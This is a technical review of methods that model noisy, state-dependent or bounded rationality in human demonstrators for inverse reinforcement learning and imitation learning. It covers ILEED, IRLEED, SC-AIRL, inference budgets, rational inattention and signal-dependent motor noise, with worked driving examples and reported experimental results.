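Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly let noise vary with something other than the state, although van der Laan and colleagues keep the usual single temperature, fixed at 1. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) sorts unlabelled trips into groups, each with one of several rewards and one of several temperatures. This can distinguish careful from careless trips towards the same goal, but the temperature stays constant within a trip, so a driver who is steady on the motorway and erratic in town would get a single intermediate value.

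*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the task its own rationality value. When the robot asks a person to demonstrate again while attending to particular features, the model assigns those features a high value and the others a low one, and assumes that the same reward underlies both sets of demonstrations. Because the robot asks for attention to specific features, the researchers don't have to infer from the person's choices where that attention was.

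*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, which learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. The rationality coefficient β depends on the context of each comparison, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. Because each comparison is a single choice with no later steps, β can't make a situation more or less attractive to reach, and the three meanings that differ in the road network are the same here.

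## Can comparing several demonstrators show where each is unreliable?

A model with state-dependent noise has to use the same choices to estimate both which action is better in a state and how reliably the expert takes it. Records from several people may help to separate the two. If drivers share a goal but are unreliable at different junctions, the reliable drivers at each junction show what the others were trying to do.

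Since the 1970s, statisticians have compared annotators with one another to estimate how often they make mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adapted this idea to sequences of actions. They note that this is harder because two demonstrators may never visit the same state, and the best policy may mix actions instead of having one right answer.

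### How ILEED works

Their method, ILEED, describes each state by a short list of numbers f(s), called an *embedding*. Each number is meant to measure how much acting well in that state depends on a particular skill. Demonstrator i has a matching list ω_i, which measures how good that person is at each skill. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives f(s)·ω_i, and the demonstrator's *expertise* in the state is

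ρ_i(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(s)·ω_i)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's policy is then

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/k,

where π* is an optimal policy that everyone shares and k is the number of actions. In words, the demonstrator follows the optimal policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action blindly. For continuous actions such as steering, π* is a mixture of bell curves, and lower expertise widens them.

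The algorithm searches for the π*, f and ω that make the recorded actions most likely. Its input data identify who produced each record but not who is skilled. With every ρ fixed at 1, the algorithm becomes *behavioural cloning*, which copies how often the demonstrators as a group chose each action.

ILEED learns a policy and not a reward, so it has no value gaps and its expertise is not an inverse temperature. The commuter who picks the faster turn 95% of the time at the motorway exit and 60% at the side street has the same temperature at both. If the optimal policy always takes the faster turn, this driver's expertise is 0.9 at the exit and 0.2 at the side street. A second commuter with the same reward and half the temperature would pick the faster turn 99.7% and 69% of the time. The first commuter has 91% of the second one's expertise at the exit but only 52% at the side street. ILEED's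 estimate of their relative skill would therefore depend on the junction, although each driver's temperature is the same at both.

### One driver, two drivers, three drivers

Suppose a driver turns right at a junction 80% of the time. Perfect expertise fits this record if the optimal policy itself turns right 80% of the time. An expertise of 0.6 fits just as well if the optimal policy always turns right, because 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Every value in between fits too. (Lerner's β(s) also needs several people, for a similar reason.)

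A second driver turns right 65% of the time at the same junction. That is 15 points above an even split, compared with 30 for the first driver, so the second has half the expertise. This comparison shows which driver is more reliable at that junction, but it doesn't determine either driver's level of expertise. The first and second drivers' levels could be 1 and 0.5, or 0.6 and 0.3.

Comparing demonstrators is least likely to reveal the weaknesses they all share. If all drivers become twice as erratic at a confusing roundabout, their behaviour there looks the same as it would if the optimal policy were more mixed. In chess, complex positions and short clocks seem to affect players of every strength, so comparing players does little to reveal the noise these conditions cause.

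Beliaev and colleagues prove that the ambiguity disappears under a certain condition. Every rival explanation of the behaviour in a state multiplies every demonstrator's expertise there by the same factor. If the skills a state needs are a combination of the skills that other states need, a person's expertise in that state follows from their expertise in those other states. The factors must preserve this relationship for every demonstrator at once, and often they can do so only if they all equal 1.

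For example, let one junction test reading signs, let another test judging gaps in traffic, and let both skills help at a third. The embeddings are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so the log-odds of a driver's expertise at the third junction are the sum of the log-odds at the other two. The optimal policy always turns right, and three drivers turn right this often:

| Driver | Signs | Gaps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
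| Ana | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Ben | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Cara | 90% | 90% | 97% |

Ana's true expertise is 0.80, 0.50 and 0.80 at the three junctions. If the optimal policy turned right 95% of the time at the first two junctions and 94% at the third, her record would imply an expertise of 0.89, 0.56 and 0.91, which also satisfies the rule about log-odds. Ben's record fits both explanations too, so two drivers are not enough to tell which is right. Under the second explanation, Cara's expertise would be 0.89 at each of the first two junctions and 0.98 at the third, and she would turn right at the third 93% of the time. She actually does so 97% of the time, so only the true explanation fits all three drivers. Telling 97% from 93% takes a few hundred visits, though.

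Two demonstrators can be enough if their recorded actions show that they make no errors in some state. In an example by Beliaev and colleagues, neither person ever takes one of the three actions in one state. Random errors would sometimes produce that action, so both people must be perfect there. ILEED then recovers the optimal policy in all three states. Behavioural cloning averages the two people, so in two of the states it takes the best action 60% of the time, while the optimal policy takes it 80% of the time.

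The proof assumes that the analyst already knows the embeddings, that the model of errors is correct, and that every demonstrator visits every state. But ILEED has to learn the embeddings from the same data. If every junction needed its own unrelated skill, a driver's skill at one junction would not help estimate their skill at another, and adding more drivers would not resolve the ambiguity.

### What the experiments found

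Beliaev and colleagues report that letting expertise depend on the state did not improve performance in the first three of their four experiments. In those three, they used one expertise value per demonstrator.

The first experiment used small simulated grid-worlds, with ten demonstrators who mixed a trained policy with random actions. When one demonstrator was 99% reliable and the other nine were 1% reliable, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 in a world with obstacles, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. Each demonstrator's reliability was the same in every state, so the experiment could not test whether ILEED detects state-dependent reliability.

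In the second experiment, six people remotely operated a robot arm that had to place a square nut on a rod. Two were good operators, two were average and two were poor, and each gave 50 demonstrations. Across seven combinations of these groups, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for a strong version of behavioural cloning. But the two methods tied at 78% when they learned from all six people, where differences in skill were greatest. ILEED's largest gains, of seven or eight percentage points, came when it learned from two operators of the same grade. With only three training runs per result, it isn't clear that accounting for expertise produced the improvement.

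The third experiment used online chess endgames with only kings and pawns. The researchers sorted players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. Estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 to 0.933. The learned policy still played very poorly, losing 3.3 pawns of value per move, but it did better than behavioural cloning (4.0) and random moves (12.3).

The null result for the robot and chess data is only weak evidence that human noise is constant. Performance depends on the learned policy, which may hardly improve even if the noise varies. Pooling chess players by rating hides individual weaknesses, and a position that confuses all five groups could make the learned policy look more mixed. The result still suggests that one number per person captures most of what ILEED can use in data like these.

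The fourth experiment made state dependence essential. An agent had to pass through three grid-worlds in a row: unlocking a door, crossing a strip of lava and walking to a goal. Each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert in one world. In the other two, they followed the trained policy only some of the time and otherwise acted at random:

| Reliability outside own speciality | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
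|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

At the noisiest setting, ILEED scored only 0.19 without the state embeddings and 0.10 without the demonstrators' identities, so it needed both. Its advantage over the best demonstrator disappeared once every demonstrator was at least 50% reliable in every state.

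These demonstrators erred exactly as ILEED assumes, and their specialities barely overlapped. Beliaev and colleagues say they have not yet compared the recovered expertise with the true expertise when it depends on the state. The experiment therefore shows that ILEED can combine demonstrators' strengths, but it does not show whether ILEED correctly identifies where each one is unreliable.

### Mistakes that are not blind guesses

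ILEED can distinguish experts from novices because it assumes that mistakes are uniformly random, and so treats consistent behaviour as skill. Real novices, however, often make the same mistake every time.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested this with four simulated robots and six demonstrators. The demonstrators' errors came from a poorly trained policy instead of random actions. ILEED scored higher than behavioural cloning in five of eight tests and lower in three, so estimating expertise brought no consistent benefit.

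Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator took each action. An action that comes mostly from skilled demonstrators is probably good, and demonstrators who mostly take good actions are probably skilled, so the algorithm alternates between scoring actions and rating demonstrators. But swapping "good" and "bad" throughout would explain the disagreements equally well, so an expert has to label a few actions. Pan and colleagues used five labels and found that one worked about as well.

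LEOS-IL scored several times higher than ILEED on most tests, although unlike ILEED it also trained in the simulator. LEOS-IL depends on demonstrators differing enough in skill. When the share of optimal actions ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators, its initial classification of actions was almost perfect. When the share ranged only from 5% to 15%, just 43% to 79% of the actions it classified as optimal were optimal, though later training in the simulator corrected many of these errors. LEOS-IL also gives each demonstrator a single overall expertise level, so it does not estimate where each one is weak.

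### IRLEED: one reward, personal biases

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend the approach to rewards. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i the reward and policy

r_i(s,a) = (θ + ε_i)·φ(s,a)

π_i(a|s) proportional to exp( β_i Q_i(s,a) ),

where φ(s,a) are the features, θ is the reward that everyone shares, ε_i is a personal bias and β_i is the demonstrator's *precision*, the rationality coefficient of earlier sections. Q_i comes from the soft Bellman equations with reward r_i and temperature 1/β_i. With no biases and every β_i equal to 1, this is ordinary MCE.

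The algorithm adjusts ε_i until the model matches demonstrator i's feature totals. It adjusts θ using all the demonstrators' mismatches, each multiplied by β_i, so steadier demonstrators influence θ more.

Behaviour depends on these parameters only through the product β_i(θ + ε_i). Suppose one driver's products are 0.4 for a minute saved and 0.8 for a pound of toll avoided, and another's are 0.2 and 0.4. Both would pay 50p to save a minute, so the simplest explanation is that the second driver is half as precise. A third driver, with products of 0.4 and 0.2, would pay £2 to save a minute. Changing precision scales both products equally and leaves this trade-off the same, so the difference must come from a personal bias. IRLEED therefore treats differences in trade-offs as bias, and can treat differences in the overall size of the products as precision.

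The split still isn't unique. The shared reward could even be zero, with the personal biases accounting for all the behaviour. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases in the general version of their method. The fitted θ then represents what the demonstrators have in common, including any mistake they all make. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood, but other values can too, and they don't guarantee that the method recovers the true one.

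Because IRLEED gives each demonstrator a single β_i, it also can't represent a driver as precise on the motorway and erratic in town. If the features distinguish junction X from junction Y, IRLEED can still fit the driver who is steady at X and erratic at Y as MCE with free rewards does, by making a minute count about seven times as much at X. The driver's confusion at Y then appears as a personal bias about the value of time there. The shared reward may still be correct if the other drivers are steady at both junctions, but a navigation system that relied on this driver's own fitted reward would misjudge how much the driver values time at Y.

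The experiments mostly measure how well the learned policy performs. In a grid-world, the researchers used the IRLEED model to simulate groups of five demonstrators, with 121 combinations of average precision and bias. IRLEED's policies outperformed those of maximum-entropy IRL by 30% on average. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were biased but precise, which suggests that most of it came from modelling bias rather than noise. In one illustrated case, the demonstrators visited a corner too often and ordinary IRL overvalued it. IRLEED largely corrected this error.

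IRLEED learned to play the game Lunar Lander from three simulated demonstrators that were biased and imprecise. Without practising in the game, it scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator. ILEED scored 0.84 times as much as that demonstrator, and IQ-Learn, the IRL method on which IRLEED was built, scored 0.81 times as much.

The only human data came from two Atari games. Adding recordings of human players to those of a simulated expert raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert, while IQ-Learn hardly improved. But IRLEED treated the human recordings as a single source, and their colours and frame rate differed from the simulator's. The humans had also scored higher than the simulated expert in both games. The experiment therefore tests whether IRLEED can cope with mismatched recordings, and provides little evidence of how human precision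 varies. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward only in the grid-world.

### When nobody knows the whole task

A demonstrator can be ignorant about particular places without acting randomly there. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts and 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew a different shortcut and walked past the rest. Together the demonstrators knew all the shortcuts, but 19 of the 20 ignored any given one.

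As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of maximum-entropy IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The error measures how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best possible under the inferred reward. Kim and colleagues' alternative keeps every reward under which each demonstrator loses no more than a stated amount, then chooses one that clearly separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. Its error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 over the same range, but someone has to state how much each demonstrator might be losing. The maximum-entropy model in this comparison gave every demonstrator a precision of 1 and no personal bias, so the comparison did not test the full IRLEED method.

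Weaker demonstrators can also help show how much better one action is than another, which an optimal demonstrator's choices alone do not. If an optimal driver always turns right, the right turn could be better by any amount. If another driver always turns left and is known to lose at most one unit of reward by doing so, the right turn is better by between 0 and 1 units. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. Extra demonstrators narrow the possible rewards most when they act differently from the optimal expert but perform almost as well. The result requires an optimal expert and known limits on how much the others lose.

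### When people want different things

All of these methods assume that the demonstrators share a goal. Suppose seven of ten drivers always turn right at a junction, and the other three always turn left because they like the coffee shop there. Under ILEED, the best explanation is that the optimal policy always turns right, the seven drivers have an expertise of 1, and the other three have an expertise of 0. An expertise of 0 means turning at random, even though these three always turn left. If seven drivers had turned left for coffee and three had turned right, ILEED would have rated the coffee drinkers as the experts.

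Comparing repeat visits is a simple way to check whether drivers turn at random. Random drivers would make the same turn on two visits only half the time, while the coffee drinkers always do. An analyst who finds consistent people among those assigned low expertise should suspect different goals, different knowledge or a habitual mistake. IRLEED would instead give the coffee drinkers a personal bias, which fits their behaviour better. But it treats that bias as inaccuracy about the true reward, and the routes don't show whether preferring the coffee shop is an error.

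Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, tested how assuming the wrong goal affects estimates of expertise. They simulated people steering a robot through zones with different rules, and jointly estimated each person's preferences and temperature without comparing people. This was possible partly because they limited the size of the reward weights. When they assigned everyone the same incorrect preferences, the estimates of expertise were worse, especially for people of medium and high skill. For people of low skill, observing up to 40 episodes improved the joint estimates but not the estimates that assumed the wrong preferences.

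The same problem arises when companies train language models on people's choices between answers. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) lets each person's rationality coefficient vary with the question. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each person a separate coefficient for each category of question, but treats the coefficients as known. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) learns the coefficients from context, jointly with the reward. These models can represent people who are reliable on some subjects and not on others. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) assumes that people share a utility function and differ only in expertise or context, but acknowledges that their values sometimes differ too.

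Some evidence suggests that one precision per person is too simple for this kind of data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency depends on the combination of person and topic, and is not a stable trait that personal characteristics predict. In one of its two datasets, inconsistency varied more between themes than between people. The options in some themes may have been closer in value, or those themes may make everyone noisier, which is the kind of noise that comparing people is worst at detecting.

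Chess therefore suits these methods better than driving or medicine. Adding clinicians to the data would not show whether those who disagree differ in skill, goals or what they know about the patient.

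## Can the randomness be derived from its cause, such as short planning or noisy movement?

An entropy weight μ(s) describes how random an expert is in each state but doesn't explain why. The alternative is to model what produces the randomness, such as planning that stops early or muscles that lose precision under load, and derive the noise in each state from that model. Such a model needs fewer free parameters than one with a separate weight for each state. It also rules out some patterns of behaviour, so data can prove it wrong.

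### A driver who looks two steps ahead

Suppose a driver adds up the rewards of the next two steps on each road, ignores everything later, and chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1. The right-hand road leads to a payoff of 5. The driver has no further choices on either road, and rewards are not discounted.

| Where the payoffs are | Full planner goes right | Two-step planner goes right |
|---|---|---|
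| 5 units one step along the right-hand road | 99% | 99% |
| 5 units three steps along the right-hand road | 99% | 50% |
| The same, plus 1 unit one step along the left-hand road | 98% | 27% |

An analyst who knows the payoffs and assumes full planning would fit a temperature of 1 to the first row and an infinite temperature to the second, although the driver's temperature never changes. No temperature fits the third row, because the driver usually takes the worse road there.

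Short planning and a high noise level also lead to different forecasts. With only 50 visits to the second junction, the analyst could not reliably tell 50% from 62%, and might settle on an entropy weight of 10, which predicts 62%. If the payoff doubled to 10 units, that weight would predict 73%, but the two-step planner would stay at 50%. If the payoff instead stayed at 5 units but moved to one step away, the two-step planner would choose it almost every time, while the weight would still predict 62%.

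### Do people stop planning early?

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost a known amount, and the volunteers had to plan a sequence of two to eight moves that would give the highest total. Some moves carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group.

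For 77% of people's choices, a model that searched every possible sequence of moves gave the higher value to the chosen move. The best model did so for 91%. In that model, the search may stop after any move and ignore later moves, and the chance of stopping can be different after a large loss. The estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 volunteers.

Stopping there did no harm in the group with losses of 140, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. It led to worse results in the other two groups, but giving each group its own stopping rates did not improve the model. Huys and colleagues conclude that stopping is a reflex, not a sensible way to save effort. Volunteers also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but including early stopping improved the model even after allowing for this.

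People's choices also depended on where they came in the plan. With three moves to plan, people would accept a large loss to reach a bigger reward after it. When the same three-move sequence came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid it. Short planning therefore produced a consistent bias against certain moves, which a higher temperature represents badly.

Planning depth does not explain all the errors. From one box, pressing one key lost 20 but opened the way to a large reward. With at least two moves left, people rightly pressed it 90% of the time. With only one move left, the reward was out of reach and the other key would have won 20, yet people chose the losing key about 40% of the time. This was the easiest planning problem in the task. To explain these choices, Huys and colleagues had to add to their model an attraction to boxes that had usually paid off before.

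Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite further evidence from a 2016 experiment by Keramati and others, in which people made three choices in a row. A weighted combination of planning depths fitted their choices better than any single depth. Kim and colleagues also use the experiment as evidence that time pressure can make planning shallower, which would help explain why chess players make more mistakes when short of time. They report that in Google Maps, IRL with a ten-step horizon predicts routes at least as well as IRL with an unlimited one. The ten-step model uses the same horizon everywhere, so it can't show whether drivers look further ahead in some places than in others.

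### Four planners and a router

Kim and colleagues let the horizon vary. Their method, SC-AIRL, builds on AIRL, the adversarial method that learns a reward along with a policy. SC-AIRL first learns one reward and four policies π_h that share it, each with a different planning depth h. It then freezes them and fits a *router*, a small neural network that gives the probability p(h|s) of each depth in each state. The predicted behaviour is the mixture

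π(a|s) = Σ_h p(h|s) π_h(a|s).

The policies don't ignore what lies beyond their horizon, as the two-step driver does. Each has a *critic* V, a learned estimate of the long-run value of each state. After every step, the algorithm computes how much better things turned out than the critic expected,

δ_k = r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k),

and judges an action by the sum of these surprises over h steps,

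A_h = δ_0 + wδ_1 + … + w^(h−1) δ_(h−1), with w = 0.94.

As Kim and colleagues point out, if the critic is exactly right, the surprises after the first average zero, so A_h has the same average for every h. Depth matters only because real critics make errors, and a shallow policy depends more on its critic. "Depth" in SC-AIRL is therefore a setting of the training algorithm that may or may not correspond to how far ahead a person looks. It did affect behaviour on the driving task. In one training run, the policy with h = 12 crashed in 87% of simulated drives and the policy with h = 24 in 78%.

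The researchers tested SC-AIRL on two simulated road tasks and fitted a separate model to each participant. In one task, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads on foot, and the planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the depths ranged from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The drivers were hardly experts in the everyday sense, since 72% of the recorded drives ended in a collision.

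The scores below come from maps and traffic scenarios not used in training. Accuracy is how often the person took the model's most probable action, and log-loss is in nats per action.

| Method | Accuracy, pedestrians | Log-loss, pedestrians | Accuracy, drivers | Log-loss, drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One depth only | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
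| Depth weights fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

SC-AIRL was the best of the methods that learn a reward. When the researchers let the models control the simulated pedestrian, the standard AIRL policy stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than the participants did, and SC-AIRL cut this difference to 4.9 points. Behavioural cloning, which learns no reward, predicted the participants' actions better than SC-AIRL on both tasks. In the driving task, participants pressed no key in 79.4% of the steps left out of training, so always predicting "no key" would have been more accurate than SC-AIRL.

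### Depth, or just a mixture?

The improvement in log-loss comes mostly from reducing overconfidence. Guessing uniformly among five actions gives a log-loss of ln 5, or 1.61. Standard AIRL did far worse because it gave almost no probability to many actions that people took. Raising its temperature without limit would have lowered its loss to 1.61 on both tasks, closing nearly all of the gap with SC-AIRL. A well-chosen temperature should do better still. Mixing policies also reduces overconfidence, because an equal mixture of four policies gives every action at least a quarter of the probability that any one of them gives it.

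Accuracy is a better test, since changing the temperature of a finished policy doesn't change which action is most probable. For the drivers, Kim and colleagues also replaced the router with weights that were the same in every state, while keeping the four policies. In one training run, the steps from standard AIRL to SC-AIRL were:

| Method | Accuracy | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 62.4% | 4.39 |
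| One depth only | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Equal mixture of four depths | 68.8% | 1.53 |
| Fitted mixture, the same in every state | 69.4% | 1.51 |
| Router that depends on the state | 72.0% | 1.44 |

Of the 9.6 points gained, 2.7 came from limiting the depth, 4.3 from mixing several policies, and 2.6 from letting the mixture depend on the state. Even those last 2.6 points might not be due to depth. The router learns directly from the participants' actions, so it would probably improve the predictions of any four different policies. A fair test would give a router four policies of the same depth from different training runs, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

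Kim and colleagues also don't compare SC-AIRL with a state-dependent temperature. This comparison matters most here because entropy weights fitted together with the reward could also change the most probable action. They acknowledge that noise that changes only near a vehicle could look like a change in planning depth.

Their simulations show that fitting a router can easily produce apparent variation between states where none exists. They generated behaviour from agents whose mixture of depths was the same in every state, then fitted new routers to it. For pedestrians, the new routers still showed a typical dependence between state and depth of 0.25 nats, compared with 0.43 nats for the routers fitted to the real participants.

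The inferred depths are also hard to interpret. Near a vehicle, the router shifted towards shallower policies for pedestrians and deeper ones for drivers. A theory in which danger shortens planning would predict only the pedestrian shift. Among drivers, the size of the shift had a correlation of 0.42 with self-reported impulsivity after controlling for task score. But the shifts estimated for the same drivers in different training runs correlated at only about 0.2, so the individual estimates are unreliable.

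Allowing for depth changed the inferred reward only modestly. The rewards from SC-AIRL and standard AIRL had an average correlation of 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two training runs of SC-AIRL agreed only slightly better, at 0.80 and 0.87. The researchers trained every version of AIRL with hand-set bonuses and penalties for how an episode ended, such as −50 for a driver's collision, and these may account for part of the agreement.

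SC-AIRL constrains the predicted behaviour much less than a planner of fixed depth does. Its router can output any mixture of the four policies in any state, so it can make the behaviour more or less random wherever those policies disagree. A free μ(s) can adjust the randomness in much the same way. The router can also change which action is most probable, which μ(s) cannot do if the values stay fixed.

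### A budget for thinking

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) use a more restrictive model in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. They object that under the softmax, an action's probability depends on its value but not on how hard that value is to work out. In their example, someone in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. The person goes to the orange star when it is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when finding the orange star takes a harder search, even though the best path to it is no longer than before.

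In their model, the person draws a budget b at each step from a distribution p(b|i) that belongs to person or group i, searches for b steps, and then acts on the result:

π_i(a|s) = Σ_b p(b|i) π(a|s, b).

The distribution of planning budgets is the same in every state, but the randomness of the expert's behaviour still varies because a small budget is enough for an easy problem and too small for a hard one. Fitting is computationally feasible if the search is an *anytime algorithm*, one that can stop at any point and still give an answer, because a single long search then also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets.

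Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents who searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes. Their method recovered each agent's search depth almost perfectly, while a softmax model fitted about the same temperature to all five. Their method predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for the softmax model. The comparison favours their method, because the agents followed exactly the model it assumes. Guessing at random among four directions would be right about 25% of the time, so the softmax model seems to have fitted unusually badly.

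In a harder test, on human chess moves, the researchers grouped players by their own rating, by their opponent's rating or by the speed of the game, and fitted a distribution of budgets to each group. The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as expected if the budgets measure thinking. But the gain in prediction was tiny. The model with budgets that varied by player rating predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% for a fixed amount of search and 42.1% for a network that imitates players without searching.

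The chess results don't show whether budgets explain errors better than noise does, because the alternative model varied another search setting rather than a temperature. Jacob and colleagues compared budgets with temperatures in a game where people described colours to a partner. Both models predicted the intended colour about 83 to 84% of the time. The budget model was 0.1 percentage points more accurate when players were grouped by skill, and 0.8 points less accurate when rounds were grouped by difficulty.

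### When attention has a price

People may also err because they don't look carefully. Economists model this as *rational inattention*. The driver knows from experience how often each road is best, but has to pay to find out which is best today. The price is λ for each nat of information that the choice carries about the situation, which works out as

λ × the average of KL( π(·|s), p ),

where p(a) is how often the driver takes road a overall. Maximum causal entropy charges for departures from random choice, whereas here the driver pays for departures from habit. The best policy is

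π(a|s) proportional to p(a) exp( Q(s,a)/λ ).

This is a softmax tilted towards habitual actions. If the driver takes all roads equally often, it is the ordinary softmax with temperature λ.

For example, suppose the motorway is the better road on 80% of mornings and the back road on the other 20%. Whichever road is better is better by the same amount, and λ = 1. Solving for the habit p and the policy together gives:

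| Value gap | Right choice on motorway mornings | Right choice on back-road mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | 47% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 93% |

With a gap of 1, checking the traffic isn't worth the effort, so the driver takes the motorway every day. With a gap of 2, the driver is nearly always right on ordinary mornings and wrong more than half the time on unusual ones. The value gap and the effort of checking are the same on both, so an analyst who assumed a plain softmax would infer a large difference in noise. At the larger gap, this difference mostly disappears.

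Unlike a free μ(s), the model predicts that if roadworks made the back road the better choice on half of all mornings, the driver's errors would become equally common on both kinds of morning, even though no value gap had changed. The habit might also explain some of the last-move errors in the experiment by Huys and colleagues, where people kept moving to a box that usually led to a reward. But the number of moves left was on the screen, so it should have taken little effort to check.

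### Movements that spread as they grow

Some of the randomness in reaching, steering and eye movements comes from the body. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, trace the standard model to a 1998 paper by Harris and Wolpert, *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning*. In that model, the spread of a movement grows in proportion to the size of the nervous system's command to the muscles. *Modeling Inter-trial Variability of Saccade Trajectories* models this in eye movements as random noise multiplied by the control signal, and adds a second source of the same kind earlier in the chain of neurons.

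Measurements support the idea that motor noise grows with the command, but not always in strict proportion. *Neural Control Adaptation to Motor Noise Manipulation* reports that fluctuations in muscle activity were about 20% as large as the command in both muscles tested. Earlier studies found 10 to 30% for the firing of motor neurons and usually less than 6% for muscle force, probably because muscle smooths out fast fluctuations. In *Performing Isometric Force Control in Combination with a Cognitive Task*, people held a steady force at 10% and 50% levels. The spread was about 3.5 times as large at the higher level, rather than the five times that strict proportion would predict.

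The cause is less certain than the pattern. In 2012, *Optimal Control of Saccades by Spatial-Temporal Activity Patterns*, which looked for proportional noise in the brain cells that drive monkeys' eye movements, described the experimental evidence for it as still limited. A later simulation study of muscle is titled *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*. If that is right, the spread may still grow with force, but an analyst couldn't assume that the muscles and their nerves determine it.

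Signal-dependent noise makes steering corrections vary more when the car is further from the centre of the lane, because the car then needs larger corrections and larger corrections are noisier. Maximum causal entropy (MCE) could not produce this pattern in the lane-keeping example, because the quadratic reward forced the corrections to have the same variance everywhere.

It also changes what a sensible person aims for. Suppose a hand is a distance x from its target and the person sends a command u, which moves it by u plus a random error with standard deviation c|u|. If effort costs ru², the expected cost is

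(x + u)² + c²u² + ru²,

and the best command is u = −x/(1 + c² + r). The person deliberately aims a little short, because big commands are imprecise. Under entropy weights, by contrast, noise attracts the expert.

In the formula, noise and effort affect the average movement only through the sum c² + r, so assuming the wrong noise model distorts the inferred cost. If c = 0.3 and r = 0.01, an analyst who assumes constant noise will attribute the whole sum to effort and conclude that r is 0.10, ten times too high. The spread of the movements depends directly on c, so it can be used to separate noise from effort.

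### Inferring costs from noisy movements

Schultheis and colleagues built an inverse method on this model. The position, speed and other physical quantities make up a state x, which changes according to

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + constant noise + noise proportional to u_t.

The person's observations of the state x have their own errors, which may grow with the size of what they observe. To minimise a cost that is quadratic in the state and the command, the person keeps a running estimate x̃ of the state and chooses commands u = −L x̃, where the matrix L comes from solving this control problem.

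The experimenter sees the movement but not the commands or the person's estimate x̃, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over that estimate. At each time step, it predicts the next state and the next estimate together, calculates how likely the observed movement was under that prediction, and updates its distribution over the estimate. Multiplying random noise by an uncertain command produces a distribution with no convenient form, so the algorithm replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The product of the likelihoods from each step is the approximate likelihood of the whole movement. The algorithm then searches for the costs that maximize this likelihood, solving the control problem again for every set of costs it tries.

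In their main test, the researchers simulated arm movements and tried to recover three costs: effort, speed at the end of the movement, and acceleration at the end. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale:

| Noise assumed during inference | Error in recovered costs |
|---|---|
| Signal-dependent | 0.027 |
| Constant, at the average level in the simulated movements | 0.702 |
| Constant, with the signal-dependent part left out | 1.766 |

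If these are natural logarithms, the typical errors are factors of about 1.03, 2.0 and 5.8. The middle row shows that an analyst can know exactly how noisy the movements are on average and still get the costs wrong by a factor of two, because the analyst's model puts the noise in the wrong places.

The method also recovered most costs closely in simulated eye movements and in 2,000 randomly generated problems. In all these tests, the simulated person followed the model that the method assumes, and the method was given the noise coefficients, so it had to infer only the costs. The researchers consider this reasonable because people who study movement often have accurate measurements of the noise and usually know least about the costs. Few analysts of driving or medicine have such measurements.

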